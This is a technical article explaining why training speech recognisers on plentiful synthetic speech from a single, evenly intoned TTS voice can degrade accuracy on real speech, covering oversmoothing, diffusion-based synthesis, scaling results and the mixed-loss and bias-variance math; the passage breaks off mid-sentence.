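# How synthetic speech from a single voice shifts what a model learns

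## Speech, synthetic voices and learning from examples

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into audible speech. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, do the reverse. Developers train a recogniser on many recordings paired with correct transcripts, but these pairs are slow and expensive to collect from people. A TTS system can produce any number of them, since its input text serves as the transcript of its audio. Developers therefore often add synthetic speech to scarce human recordings. This often helps, but it can also make the recogniser worse at transcribing real people, particularly when the synthetic speech is plentiful and comes in a single, evenly intoned voice.

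### What a recording contains besides its words

A transcript keeps only the words, while the audio also carries information about the speaker, the prosody and the recording conditions. The speaker's age, accent, and vocal tract size and shape all affect the sound. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech, and it can make "you're leaving" a statement or a question. The recording conditions are the microphone, the room, the background noise and the line that carries the sound. For example, Switchboard, a widely used collection of telephone conversations, has 8,000 sound samples per second, while the audiobook collection LibriSpeech has 16,000, so Switchboard lacks the upper half of LibriSpeech's frequency range.

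A recogniser should produce the same text whatever the voice, mood or microphone, but this is much harder in some conditions than in others. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that people who dictate to a machine or read aloud without an audience speak more slowly and clearly, which makes them easier to transcribe than two people in conversation. Speech recorded by a distant microphone on a noisy street is harder to transcribe than speech recorded by a headset in a quiet room. Children and speakers of regional dialects can be very hard to transcribe for a recogniser trained only on adults with a standard accent.

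### How a recogniser learns

Most recognisers start by turning the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 128 bands, so a 30-second clip becomes 3,000 columns of 128 numbers. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, so the grid is often called a "mel spectrogram". A neural network then produces the transcript from this grid piece by piece, at each step assigning a probability to every letter or word fragment that could come next.

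The training software then compares the network's output with the correct transcript. For each piece of text, the error, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right piece. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a *p* of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The software adds up the losses over each sentence and averages them over a batch of examples. It then moves every parameter (adjustable number in the network) slightly in the direction that would lower the average, and repeats the process with the next batch. Whisper's second version was trained this way on 680,000 hours of speech.

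The training procedure doesn't specify which features of the sound matter. Training on many voices reduces a network's reliance on the peculiarities of any one voice, because that reliance causes mistakes on the others. If the examples contain only one voice, those mistakes never count toward the average error that training reduces.

Developers usually take a model already trained on a large general collection and continue training it on a smaller, more specialised one. This is called fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, only the new examples count towards the average, unless the developers mix some of the old ones back in.

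### How a TTS system produces speech

Speech synthesis usually uses two networks. The first takes the text and predicts a mel spectrogram, the same kind of grid that a recogniser takes as input. The second, called a vocoder, turns the grid into a waveform. The voice is set by a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds, so the same sentence with a different list comes out in a different voice. *Speech Recognition with Augmented Synthesized Speech* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2019) used lists of 256 numbers, which a separate network computed from recordings.

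Newer systems add steps to this outline. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), which can reproduce a speaker's voice in another language, first predicts a string of discrete codes from the text and the speaker embedding, then a mel spectrogram from the codes, then the waveform. Some designs skip the spectrogram and generate sound directly from the codes. But the overwhelming majority of systems that perform well still use a separate vocoder, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026).

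Developers of speech recognisers look for recordings of as many people as they can find, because a recogniser has to handle voices it hasn't heard before, whereas a TTS system can work with one pleasant voice. The 2024 draft chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition and Text-to-Speech* gives the example of LJ Speech, a popular public TTS dataset of 24 hours of one person reading audiobooks. Developers working in the major languages now have more voices available. In a later draft of the same textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe systems that learn from thousands of speakers and can then imitate a new voice from about three seconds of it. So a developer who trains on one synthetic English voice today has usually chosen to do so or accepted a default. In other languages, developers have fewer voices to choose from. For *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic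 Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) trained their TTS systems on Bible recordings by male readers only, so all the speech they generated was male.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER):

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose a person says "please move the meeting to nine" and the recogniser returns "please move meeting to mine now". The output has one deletion ("the"), one substitution ("mine" for "nine") and one insertion ("now"). Three errors against the six words spoken give a word error rate (WER) of 50%. If the two sentences can be aligned in more than one way, the scoring software uses the alignment with the fewest errors. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead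 of words and call the result the character error rate.

WER weights every word equally, so a wrong drug name raises it no more than a wrong "the". Scorers also have to decide beforehand whether "$100" and "one hundred dollars" match, and most apply rules that remove such differences.

Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates for good systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The leading systems have since averaged about 4.4% across a public leaderboard's mix of tests. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) still reports a gap between reading aloud and ordinary talk: the best systems have error rates of around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

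### Why the test speech has to be separate, and real

Developers divide their data into three sets. They train the recogniser on the training set and use the validation set to make decisions along the way, such as when to stop. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished recogniser will do on speech it has never processed. That estimate is too optimistic if the same people appear in training and testing, because the recogniser has already trained on their voices. DeRenzi and colleagues split their Hausa recordings into sets of 579.1, 3.6 and 3.4 hours, with no speaker or sentence appearing in more than one set.

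Test speech must resemble what the recogniser will meet in use, as well as being separate from the training data. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming*, adapted a Chinese recogniser to the speech of doctors who dictate findings during gastrointestinal endoscopy. They fine-tuned it entirely on synthetic speech made from endoscopy reports, added simulated endoscopy-room noise in a second round, and kept every real recording for testing. The character error rate fell from 8.15% to 3.21% on synthetic test speech, and from 20.52% to 14.14% on 600 real recordings of six doctors at work. Fine-tuning therefore helped on real speech too, but the final error rate there was more than four times the rate measured on synthetic speech.

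### When the data in use differ from the data in training

Training lowers a recogniser's average error on a sample of speech. If the sample is large and comes from the same population as future speech, that average is a good guide to the average error on future speech. This is why Rosenberg and colleagues describe recognition as most effective when training and test data come from one population. The recogniser may still do well on speech from outside that population, but a low average error in training is no reason to expect it.

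A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, and there are two kinds. If *x* is the audio and *y* is its correct transcript, the probability of a given pair is *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*x*) is how common the sound is and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely the transcript is to be right for that sound. In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) does not, so the sounds are different while the right transcript for any given sound stays the same.

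Whispering is a good example of covariate shift, because a whispered sentence has the same transcript as a spoken one but sounds very different. In the dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Zoom's system had a WER of 7.4% on quiet English and 34.7% on whispered English, mostly because it left out words. GPT-Live's WER rose only from 7.3% to 8.8%. The size of the gap between the two systems on whispers is uncertain, but even the low end of the 95% interval, which runs from about 10 to 52 points, is a large difference. Covariate shift therefore does not always do much damage. The effect depends on what the model has learned, and in this case it could not be predicted from the scores on quiet English.

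In the other kind of shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) itself changes, so the same audio calls for a different transcript. A recogniser whose training transcripts leave out every "um" will make errors for a client who wants each one written down, even if the voices and microphones are identical. Whisper had a similar problem during its development. Many of its training transcripts included the speaker's name, so the model learned to add names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Changing the voices would not have fixed this, because the problem was in the transcripts.

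Synthetic speech with correct transcripts is a case of covariate shift, because "nine" is the right answer whether a person or a program says it. But TTS systems sometimes skip words or babble at the end of a sentence, which makes the transcript wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues ran an existing recogniser over their synthetic audiobook speech and discarded any utterance with a WER above 20%, which removed between a tenth and a fifth of them. DeRenzi and colleagues discarded about 27% of the output of one of their systems after a similar check. Filtering is a fairly obvious remedy for bad labels. Synthetic speech that passes every such check and still does harm is a harder problem.

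### Why developers use synthetic speech at all

The most obvious reason to use synthetic speech is cost. DeRenzi and colleagues put human speech at more than US$100 to 150 an hour even in the best case, and most recognisers need several hundred hours. Their synthetic speech cost under 1% of that, excluding fixed costs such as building the TTS system. Much of the expense of human speech is labour, since professionals need roughly three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) studied Bambara, a language of Mali that few people read and write fluently. Just correcting a machine's draft took about 30 hours per hour of speech under supervision and 36 when the transcribers worked at home.

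Sometimes the recordings exist but developers cannot freely use them. Calls to a bank contain names and account details, and European data-protection law limits how a company may store and reuse them, as Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* Synthetic calls involve no real customer whose privacy needs protecting.

Synthetic speech also helps with rare words, because a developer can have a TTS system say any term as often as needed. In the endoscopy project, the recogniser went from getting 54.30% of medical terms right on real recordings to 87.59%. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Low-Resource ASR through Versatile TTS*, added 300 synthetic hours to 300 real hours of Chinese speech full of car-industry vocabulary and cut the character error rate from 21.32% to 13.15%. The improvement was larger for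 Min Nan, a Chinese dialect, where adding 200 synthetic hours to 200 real ones cut the rate from 55.42% to 30.00%.

For languages with hardly any recordings, synthetic speech may be the only way to get more material soon. In *Frustratingly Easy Data Augmentation for Low-Resource ASR*, Ibaraki and Chiang (2025) generated new sentences from the little text they had for four such languages, then synthesised them as speech. For one of the languages, Nashta, the word error rate fell by 14.3 percentage points.

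Results like these help explain why the practice has spread. But when Rosenberg and colleagues added a full synthetic copy of their training set in one high-quality voice, WER on clean real speech nearly tripled. A milder form of the problem occurs even with current tools and many voices. When Labrak and colleagues replaced nine-tenths of their real banking calls with unprocessed synthetic ones, WER on real calls rose from 8.68% to 11.00%, about the same as before the model had trained on any banking speech. More labelled data is normally the most dependable way to improve a recogniser, so these results raise the question of when adding correctly labelled speech makes a model worse.

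## What a single synthetic voice leaves out

Synthetic recordings tend to resemble one another more than human recordings do, so they can be a poor sample of how people talk even when each one matches its transcript exactly. Some of this sameness comes from how developers train TTS systems, and using one voice and a silent background adds to it.

### One text, many correct recordings

The same text can be read aloud correctly in many ways, even though each recording has only one correct transcript. A person can say "we leave at nine" quickly or slowly, stress "we" or "nine", and end on a falling or a rising pitch. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

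Ren, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech*, looked for this variety in LJ Speech, a set of audiobook recordings by a single reader. They gathered all the spectrogram columns for a given speech sound and plotted the distribution of energy in each frequency band. Many of the plots had several peaks, especially in the higher bands, so even one person reading in one style makes the same sound in several distinct ways. Some of that variety comes from the neighbouring sounds, which a TTS system can account for because its input is the whole sentence. The rest has no visible cause in the text.

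### Why squared error produces an average

Many TTS systems, especially older ones, learn by minimising squared error: the difference between the predicted and the recorded value, multiplied by itself. Suppose that the pitch of a word peaks at 120 Hz in half of the recordings and at 220 Hz in the other half, and that nothing in the text distinguishes the two. If the network predicts a peak of *c*, its average squared error is

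½(*c* − 120)² + ½(*c* − 220)²

The average squared error is lowest at *c* = 170, where its slope is zero. Every recording is then 50 Hz away from the prediction, so the average squared error is 2,500. A prediction of 120 Hz would be exactly right for half the recordings but 100 Hz off for the rest, which gives an average of 5,000. Training therefore moves the network towards 170 Hz, a pitch that none of the recordings has.

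The same thing happens to every number in the spectrogram. Averaging several sharp patterns produces a blurred one, like several photographs of a face laid on top of each other. This effect, called oversmoothing, makes the output smoother and less varied than real speech because the model predicts an average of several possibilities. It made speech from older statistical synthesisers sound muffled. *Ensemble prosody prediction for expressive speech synthesis* (2023) treats the flat "average prosody" of neural systems as the modern counterpart.

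Some systems minimise absolute error instead, which leads them to predict the median rather than the mean. This doesn't help much in the example, because every prediction between 120 and 220 Hz has the same average absolute error. Training therefore doesn't push the network towards a pitch that someone actually used.

The network only averages over differences that its input doesn't explain. If all the 220 Hz recordings were questions, the question mark would let the network predict 220 Hz for questions and 120 Hz for statements. In general, the variance of real speech has two parts:

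total variance = variance between the averages for different inputs + average variance within each input

A network that minimises squared error perfectly reproduces the variation that its inputs determine and loses the rest. More informative inputs let it reproduce more of the variation. Ren and colleagues measured the effect with a sharpness score borrowed from image processing. Real spectrograms scored 0.367, while those from a model trained on absolute error scored 0.072. Adding pitch, duration and loudness to the model's inputs raised the score to 0.184. A model that generated each column of the spectrogram from the previous ones scored 0.186.

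Developers can't measure extra inputs such as pitch for a new sentence, because no recording of it exists. They usually have another network predict the pitch from the text. If they train that network on squared error, the averaging happens one stage earlier.

### What one speaker and a clean recording remove

The speaker embedding is an input that lets a TTS system learn from many people without blending them into one average voice. But a developer who then uses the same embedding for every sentence removes all the variation between speakers. Generating ten thousand more sentences will add new words without restoring that variation.

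The size of the vocal tract sets the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. If we approximate the tract as a tube closed at one end, its lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times the tube's length. At 350 metres per second, a tract of 17.5 centimetres resonates at 500 Hz and one of 14 centimetres at 625 Hz. These lengths are roughly typical of a man and a woman, so the lowest resonance of the same neutral vowel can differ by a quarter between two adults. Children's tracts are even shorter, but speech from one synthetic voice reflects only a single tract size.

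A single voice usually has one accent, so a recogniser's training data might include only one of the two common pronunciations of "bath". It also has one set of timing habits, while people differ in how fast they talk, where they pause and how far they shorten common words, as when "going to" becomes "gonna". A TTS system that reads tidy written sentences won't produce the hesitations and false starts of conversation unless someone writes them into the text.

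Synthetic speech also tends to lack background noise, because TTS developers prefer to train on clean recordings. They have good reason to. In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the speech used to train a small TTS system. Its output got clearly worse once the noise was less than about 30 decibels quieter than the speech, and even a small proportion of very noisy recordings did damage. But a speech recogniser has to work in kitchens and cars and with cheap microphones, so the recordings that TTS developers throw out are often ones it needs.

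Synthetic speech can score higher on quality than even fairly clean human speech. On an automatic quality score with a maximum of five, Zhou and colleagues measured 3.91 for real LibriSpeech audiobooks and 3.99 for synthetic speech made to replace them. The gap is small, but a telephone call would presumably score much lower than LibriSpeech. Synthetic speech can also be easier to transcribe. Whisper's word error rate was 5.4% on real LibriSpeech test recordings, 4.6% on copies made with the TTS system XTTS-v2 and 4.1% on copies made with CosyVoice 2. It rose to 9.4% on copies made with ChatTTS, which imitates casual conversation.

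### Models that sample

A TTS system can learn how likely the different renditions are and pick one at random each time, rather than predict an average. Systems that generate speech as a string of discrete codes do this directly. For example, they can give two codes a probability of 50% each and then draw one.

To train a diffusion model, the software adds random noise to real spectrograms, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that it can remove it. This training also minimises squared error, but it doesn't make the model generate the average pitch. In the pitch example, heavy noise hides which kind of recording was used, so the best estimate of the original is close to the average, 170 Hz. If only a little noise remains and the noisy value is 130 Hz, the original was almost certainly 120 Hz. To generate speech, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, and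 the random starting point determines whether the result ends up near 120 or 220 Hz. An ideal diffusion model would produce each about half the time.

If synthetic speech is poor training material because of averaging, diffusion should make it better. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024) tested this in *Beyond Oversmoothing* with two TTS systems of the same design, one trained on squared error and the other as a diffusion model. TTS systems have developed a lot since then, but few experiments isolate the training method so well.

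For each test, they drew three sets of recordings from LibriHeavy, a large audiobook collection: one to train the TTS system, one to train the recogniser and one to test it. The three sets had the same speakers in the same proportions but no transcripts in common. They trained the recogniser once on synthetic speech and once on real speech, tested both versions on real speech, and divided the WER from synthetic training by the WER from real training. A ratio of 1 would mean the synthetic speech was as useful for training as the real speech. The table shows the results with the fewest and the most speakers for each amount of TTS training speech.

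| Hours of TTS training speech | Speakers | WER ratio, squared error | WER ratio, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 3.62 | 8.07 |
| 100 | 62 | 3.92 | 7.44 |
| 250 | 60 | 2.58 | 3.09 |
| 250 | 150 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 500 | 125 | 2.39 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 310 | 2.65 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2.45 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 620 | 2.48 | 1.53 |
| 2,500 | 625 | 2.42 | 1.52 |
| 2,500 | 1,531 | 2.59 | 1.46 |
| 5,000 | 1,531 | 2.42 | 1.50 |

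With 100 hours of data, squared error was far better than diffusion. The recogniser trained on diffusion speech got 78.4% of words wrong in the 25-speaker test, against 35.2% for squared error and 9.72% for real speech. Squared error produces a blurred average that is at least recognisable as speech, while a diffusion model with too little data seems to produce something worse. With more data, diffusion overtook squared error, which stopped improving after about 500 hours. Diffusion reached its best ratio, 1.46, at 2,500 hours.

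At every amount of data where Minixhofer and colleagues varied the number of speakers, the diffusion system did better with the most speakers than with the fewest. The squared-error system gained almost nothing from extra speakers and often did slightly worse, which fits the idea that it can't reproduce the added variety. However, each condition has only one result, so differences of a few hundredths don't mean much.

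Even with 1,531 voices, the best diffusion speech left the recogniser with almost 50% more errors than real speech did. Sampling and many speakers therefore don't restore everything that is missing. Part of the remaining gap may come from guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model follow its text and speaker inputs more closely and usually reduces variety. The researchers used a fairly strong guidance weight of 7.5.

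### How far more data would help

Minixhofer and colleagues summarised these results with a formula in which *D* is the amount of speech used to train the TTS system:

WER ratio ≈ *A* × *D*^(−α) + *B* × *D*^(−γ)

The first term describes the early phase, when the system is still learning to produce proper speech and each extra hour helps a lot. The second describes the later phase, when the model's own limits hold back progress. The researchers estimated α at 2.93 and γ at 0.01 for squared error, and 1.86 and 0.06 for diffusion.

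Progress slows so much because the γ values are small. Once the first term is negligible, doubling the data multiplies the ratio by 2^(−γ), which lowers it by about 4% for diffusion and by less than 1% for squared error. Minixhofer and colleagues concluded that even the diffusion system would need at least a million hours to match real speech. They called the assumption behind this estimate optimistic, since progress might stop altogether.

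The million-hour figure is rough. Going from a ratio of 1.46 to 1 with γ = 0.06 takes about 550 times as much data, or roughly 1.4 million hours. But γ values of 0.055 and 0.065, which both round to about 0.06, give 2.4 million and 0.8 million hours. The paper also describes the million hours as synthetic speech, although *D* in the formula is the speech that trains the TTS system. If those hours have to be real recordings, a developer who had them could train the recogniser on them directly.

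In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Synthetic Speech for Model Training*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) added a term for the mismatch between real and synthetic speech when the TTS system has little training data. As before, squared error gave better recognisers with small TTS datasets, and diffusion overtook it with large ones. They were somewhat more hopeful this time, concluding that synthetic speech can approximate or match real speech, but only if the TTS system has learned from a large enough collection. In their account, the important factor is coverage, meaning how much of the range of real speech the TTS system can produce.

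The experiments so far measure lost variety by its effect on a recogniser. *Quantifying the distributional distance between synthetic and real speech*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, also covers attempts to restore that variety by explicitly controlling the speaker, prosody and acoustic surroundings. These attempts lowered the WER ratio, but the improvement then levelled off.

### A small drift in speaking rate

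Synthetic speech can have the wrong average as well as too little spread around it. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared real LJ Speech recordings with synthetic versions of the same sentences, made with Tacotron 2, a well-known TTS system from 2018, and a separate vocoder. They estimated the speaking rate of each recording by dividing the approximate number of syllables, based on an automatic transcript, by the length of the audio. They kept only the 777 pairs in which the synthetic version was at least as easy to transcribe as the real one.

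The synthetic versions averaged 4.356 syllables per second and the real ones 4.222, a difference of about 3% that nobody would notice in a single sentence. But about a tenth of the synthetic sentences would need a different speaking rate for the two distributions to match.

The researchers found a possible cause in the training loss. They slowed each real recording slightly, measured how much the spectrogram error increased, and then looked for the speed-up that increased it by the same amount. The matching speed-ups were about 16 times as large as the slow-downs. A network that makes small timing errors can therefore drift towards faster speech with little increase in its training loss.

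Nishi and colleagues call the speech result preliminary, and their theory doesn't yet cover a system made of two networks. Because they divided by the full length of the audio, shorter pauses could also explain some of the difference. The broader finding is better supported by controlled tests on simulated motion, in which diffusion models and other kinds of generator produced individually plausible examples whose overall mix was wrong. Sampling therefore doesn't guarantee that a model reproduces the right proportions.

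### How varied current systems are

Most leading TTS systems now sample, so the same text in the same voice can sound different each time. This removes the crudest kind of averaging. Many systems can also clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, but how much their speech varies still depends heavily on the system.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, used seven open-source voice-cloning systems to generate the same text in the same voice five times, changing only the random seed. They converted each recording into a string of codes and counted the edits needed to turn one string into another. This score agreed fairly well with listeners' judgements of how much the prosody differed, with a correlation of 0.77, while the usual measure of pitch differences had a correlation of only 0.30.

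On LibriSpeech sentences, MaskGCT scored 139.75, CosyVoice 2 scored 134.34 and F5-TTS scored 79.59. F5-TTS is a flow-matching model, which is closely related to diffusion and also starts from random noise. It learned from the same 100,000-hour collection as MaskGCT, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap between them. Yang and colleagues think that models like F5-TTS have no explicit information about which part of the audio belongs to which part of the text, so their predictions collapse towards an average, much as they do with squared error. Randomly stretching and compressing the F5-TTS recordings by up to 20% raised the score by 27%, which was still below MaskGCT's.

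Efforts to make TTS clearer can also make it more uniform. After developers fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 to prefer more intelligible renditions, its variety score fell by 18.8%. MaskGCT's fell by only 2.9%. A developer who wants a pleasant assistant may accept less variety in exchange for clarity, but that could be a bad trade for training data.

The study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show how close the best systems come to a person who reads a sentence five times. Other work suggests that a gap remains. *Improving French Synthetic Speech Quality via SSML Prosody Control* (2025) found that natural French speech had a wider pitch range and more changes in loudness than synthetic versions. Average pitch also differed less between synthetic speakers than between the people themselves. Cloning may reproduce a person's voice better than their manner of speaking. Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026)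 argue in *Dynamic Prosody Prediction in LLM-based TTS for Improving Speaker Similarity* that current methods based on language models neglect a speaker's own prosodic style. They made clones more similar to their speakers by predicting each syllable's prosody from the speech already generated.

*Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that a recogniser trained on real children's speech had a word error rate (WER) of 8.8% on real recordings from the same collection and 4.4% on synthetic ones. It had never trained on synthetic speech, so familiarity can't explain why the cloned voices were easier to recognise. A recogniser trained on cloned voices had a WER of 16.4% on real children's speech, but only 2.1% on new synthetic clips.

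The other study, *Synthetic Twins* (2026), used synthetic Turkish speech to test recognisers rather than train them. Test sets in ready-made voices were as useful as a few dozen real recordings at most. Cloning the original speakers and, where necessary, imitating their recording channel raised a set's usefulness from that of 9 real recordings to that of 122 when the researchers compared six recognisers, and from 10 to 70 when they compared 19. Cloning recovers much of what ready-made voices lack, though a gap remained.

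### Why a natural-sounding clip says little about ten thousand

Developers usually judge a TTS system by asking listeners to rate how natural individual clips sound, then averaging the ratings. Suppose someone copied one excellent human recording ten thousand times. Every copy would get a top rating, and so would the collection, despite having no variety. The average misses this because listeners rate each clip separately, and variety depends on how the clips differ from each other. For pitch, for example, the average squared difference between two clips drawn at random is twice the variance of the collection, which can't be measured from any single clip.

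Listeners can hear flat intonation within one clip, but it may not affect their ratings. In *Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis*, Hodari, Watts and King (2019) trained several pitch models on 6.5 hours of expressive children's stories read by one woman, and took everything except pitch from the real recordings. Thirty listeners judged a model that sampled unusual renditions to be clearly more varied than one trained on squared error, but their ratings showed no significant difference in naturalness between the two. Tripling the pitch movements of the squared-error model also made it varied, but much less natural.

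Ren and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Speech they produced by running real spectrograms through a vocoder got an average rating of 3.90 out of 5. Speech from the model with extra pitch, duration and loudness information got 3.83, within the margin of error, even though its spectrograms were only half as sharp as the real ones.

*On the Problem of Text-To-Speech Model Selection for Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) compared text-to-speech (TTS) systems as sources of training speech. It found that neither an automatic naturalness score nor the intelligibility of the output reliably predicted which system would be most useful. The researchers could find out by generating a dataset and training a recogniser on it, which took less than a day. The same test would take much more time and computing power for a large model and thousands of hours of speech.

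## How a large synthetic share moves the solution that training finds

Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so if nine-tenths of them come from one synthetic voice, that voice accounts for nine-tenths of the weight in that average.

### The mixed loss

Let θ stand for all of a recogniser's parameters, L_real(θ) for its average loss on real speech and L_syn(θ) for its average loss on synthetic speech. If a fraction *s* of the training examples are synthetic, training minimises the mixed loss:

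L_mix(θ) = (1 − *s*) L_real(θ) + *s* L_syn(θ)

The synthetic share *s* is the fraction of training examples that are synthetic, counting repeats. With 100 hours of real speech and 900 hours of synthetic speech, *s* is 0.9 if the software picks recordings at random, but 0.5 if it uses each real recording nine times as often as each synthetic one.

Suppose a change to the parameters lowers the loss on synthetic speech by 0.02 and raises the loss on real speech by 0.10. At *s* = 0.5, the change raises the mixed loss by 0.04, so training disfavors it. At *s* = 0.9, it lowers the mixed loss by 0.008, so training favors it, even though the loss on real speech rises five times as much as the loss on synthetic speech falls.

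### How far the minimum moves

Let θ_r be the parameters that minimise the loss on real speech, L_real. The gradient ∇L_real lists this loss's slope with respect to each parameter. Every slope is zero at the minimum, so ∇L_real(θ_r) = 0. The gradient of the mixed loss at θ_r therefore comes only from the synthetic speech and equals *s*∇L_syn(θ_r). Unless this is zero, the mixed loss has its minimum at a different point, θ_s.

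We can estimate θ_s by assuming that the slope changes at a steady rate near θ_r:

∇L_mix(θ_s) ≈ *s*∇L_syn(θ_r) + H(θ_s − θ_r)

Here H is the curvature of the mixed loss at θ_r, a matrix that records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. The slope at the new minimum is zero, so we can set the right-hand side to zero and solve for the displacement:

θ_s − θ_r ≈ −*s* H⁻¹∇L_syn(θ_r)

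The minus sign means the parameters move downhill on the synthetic loss. H⁻¹, the inverse of H, makes the movement large in directions where the mixed loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply.

Because the real loss has no slope at θ_r, the damage depends on its own curvature there, H_real:

rise in real loss ≈ ½ (θ_s − θ_r)ᵀ H_real (θ_s − θ_r)

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. With one parameter, the rise in real loss is half the curvature times the square of the displacement. If the curvature is about the same at every synthetic share *s*, doubling *s* doubles the displacement and quadruples the rise.

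Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derived the same displacement for any cheap substitute for real data, though their expression for the rise in error lacks the factor of ½. Earlier, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) used a similar formula to estimate how a model would change without a particular training example, and credited it to statistical work from 1982.

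The solution depends on how steeply the real and synthetic losses curve, as well as on the synthetic share. Suppose a single parameter's best value is 0 for real speech and 1 for synthetic speech. If both losses curve equally, an even mix puts the minimum of the combined loss at 0.5. With the same mix, the minimum is at 0.8 if the synthetic loss curves four times as steeply as the real loss, and at 0.2 if it curves a quarter as steeply.

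There is no displacement, whatever the synthetic share, if ∇L_syn(θ_r) = 0, which means that the real-data solution is already optimal for the synthetic data. Jain and colleagues point out that two datasets can be very different by other measures and still satisfy this condition. But a recogniser that transcribes synthetic speech without error may not satisfy it. Raising the probability of a correct word from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't change the transcript, but it lowers the loss from 0.11 to 0.01, so adapting to the synthetic voice can still lower the loss.

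The formula is only reliable when the solution moves a little. According to Jain and colleagues, that requires either the synthetic share or the difference between the two kinds of data to be small. A 90% share of one flat voice is probably well outside that range, so the formula explains why the solution moves and in which direction, but doesn't accurately predict how far. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) adds that such derivations assume a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have.

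### Why a little helps and a lot harms

So far, θ_r has meant the best solution for real speech in general. A developer with few recordings can't find it, because the result of training depends on which people were recorded. Statisticians divide the resulting error into variance, the scatter among results from different samples, and bias, the distance between the average result and the truth. Synthetic speech reduces the variance by adding examples, but it also adds bias.

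An example from Jain and colleagues shows both effects. Suppose we want to estimate an average from 10 real measurements with a variance of 1, and we pool them with *m* synthetic measurements that have the same variance but are 0.4 too high on average. The expected squared error is

(*m* / (10 + *m*))² × 0.4² + 1 / (10 + *m*)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

| Synthetic points | Synthetic share | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
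|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.0178 | 0.0667 | 0.0844 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.0500 | 0.0900 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.1296 | 0.0100 | 0.1396 |

Five synthetic points cut the error from 0.100 to 0.084. With 10 the error is 0.090, and with 17 or more it is higher than with none. As the number of synthetic points, *m*, grows, the error approaches 0.16, because the estimate approaches the synthetic average and more synthetic points can't correct that.

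A developer with more real data has less to gain from synthetic data. With 100 real measurements instead of 10, the variance is already only 0.01, and seven synthetic points are enough to make the estimate worse. This may be why the same synthetic speech can improve a recogniser for a language with few recordings but harm one that already works well.

The harm in this example comes from the share of synthetic points rather than their number. If we keep all 90 but give them a combined weight of 37%, the error falls to 0.063, lower than pooling can achieve with any number of points. Jain and colleagues show that in this simple model the best weight always improves at least slightly on real data alone, however wrong the synthetic average is. Finding that weight is difficult, and they recommend using held-out real data to do it.

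Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, analyse the same mixed loss as regularisation, a term developers add to training to stop a model from fitting the accidents of a small sample. Ordinary regularisation pulls the parameters towards zero, while synthetic data pull the model towards the generator's output. In the simplest case they study, when the amount of real data grows tenfold, the amount of synthetic data that minimises their upper limit on the error grows only about sixfold, so the best synthetic share falls. Their theory predicts a U-shaped curve of error against synthetic share, which researchers have also looked for in speech.

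### A feature that never varies

Flat prosody is a different problem from a wrong average. Suppose a recogniser has to allow for speaking rate, because a long vowel in fast speech can be as brief as a short vowel in slower speech. Let *x* be the difference between the person's speaking rate and the average, and let the recogniser adjust its expected vowel length by *w* × *x*, where the correct weight *w* is 1. If every synthetic sentence has exactly the average rate, *x* is zero in all of them, and so is the adjustment, whatever the value of *w*. The synthetic speech therefore provides no evidence for or against a weight of 1.

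Without regularisation, any amount of real speech would be enough to set *w* correctly in the end. But developers usually add a small penalty on large weights. If speaking rates in real speech have a variance of 1, which gives the real loss a curvature of 1, and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, training minimises

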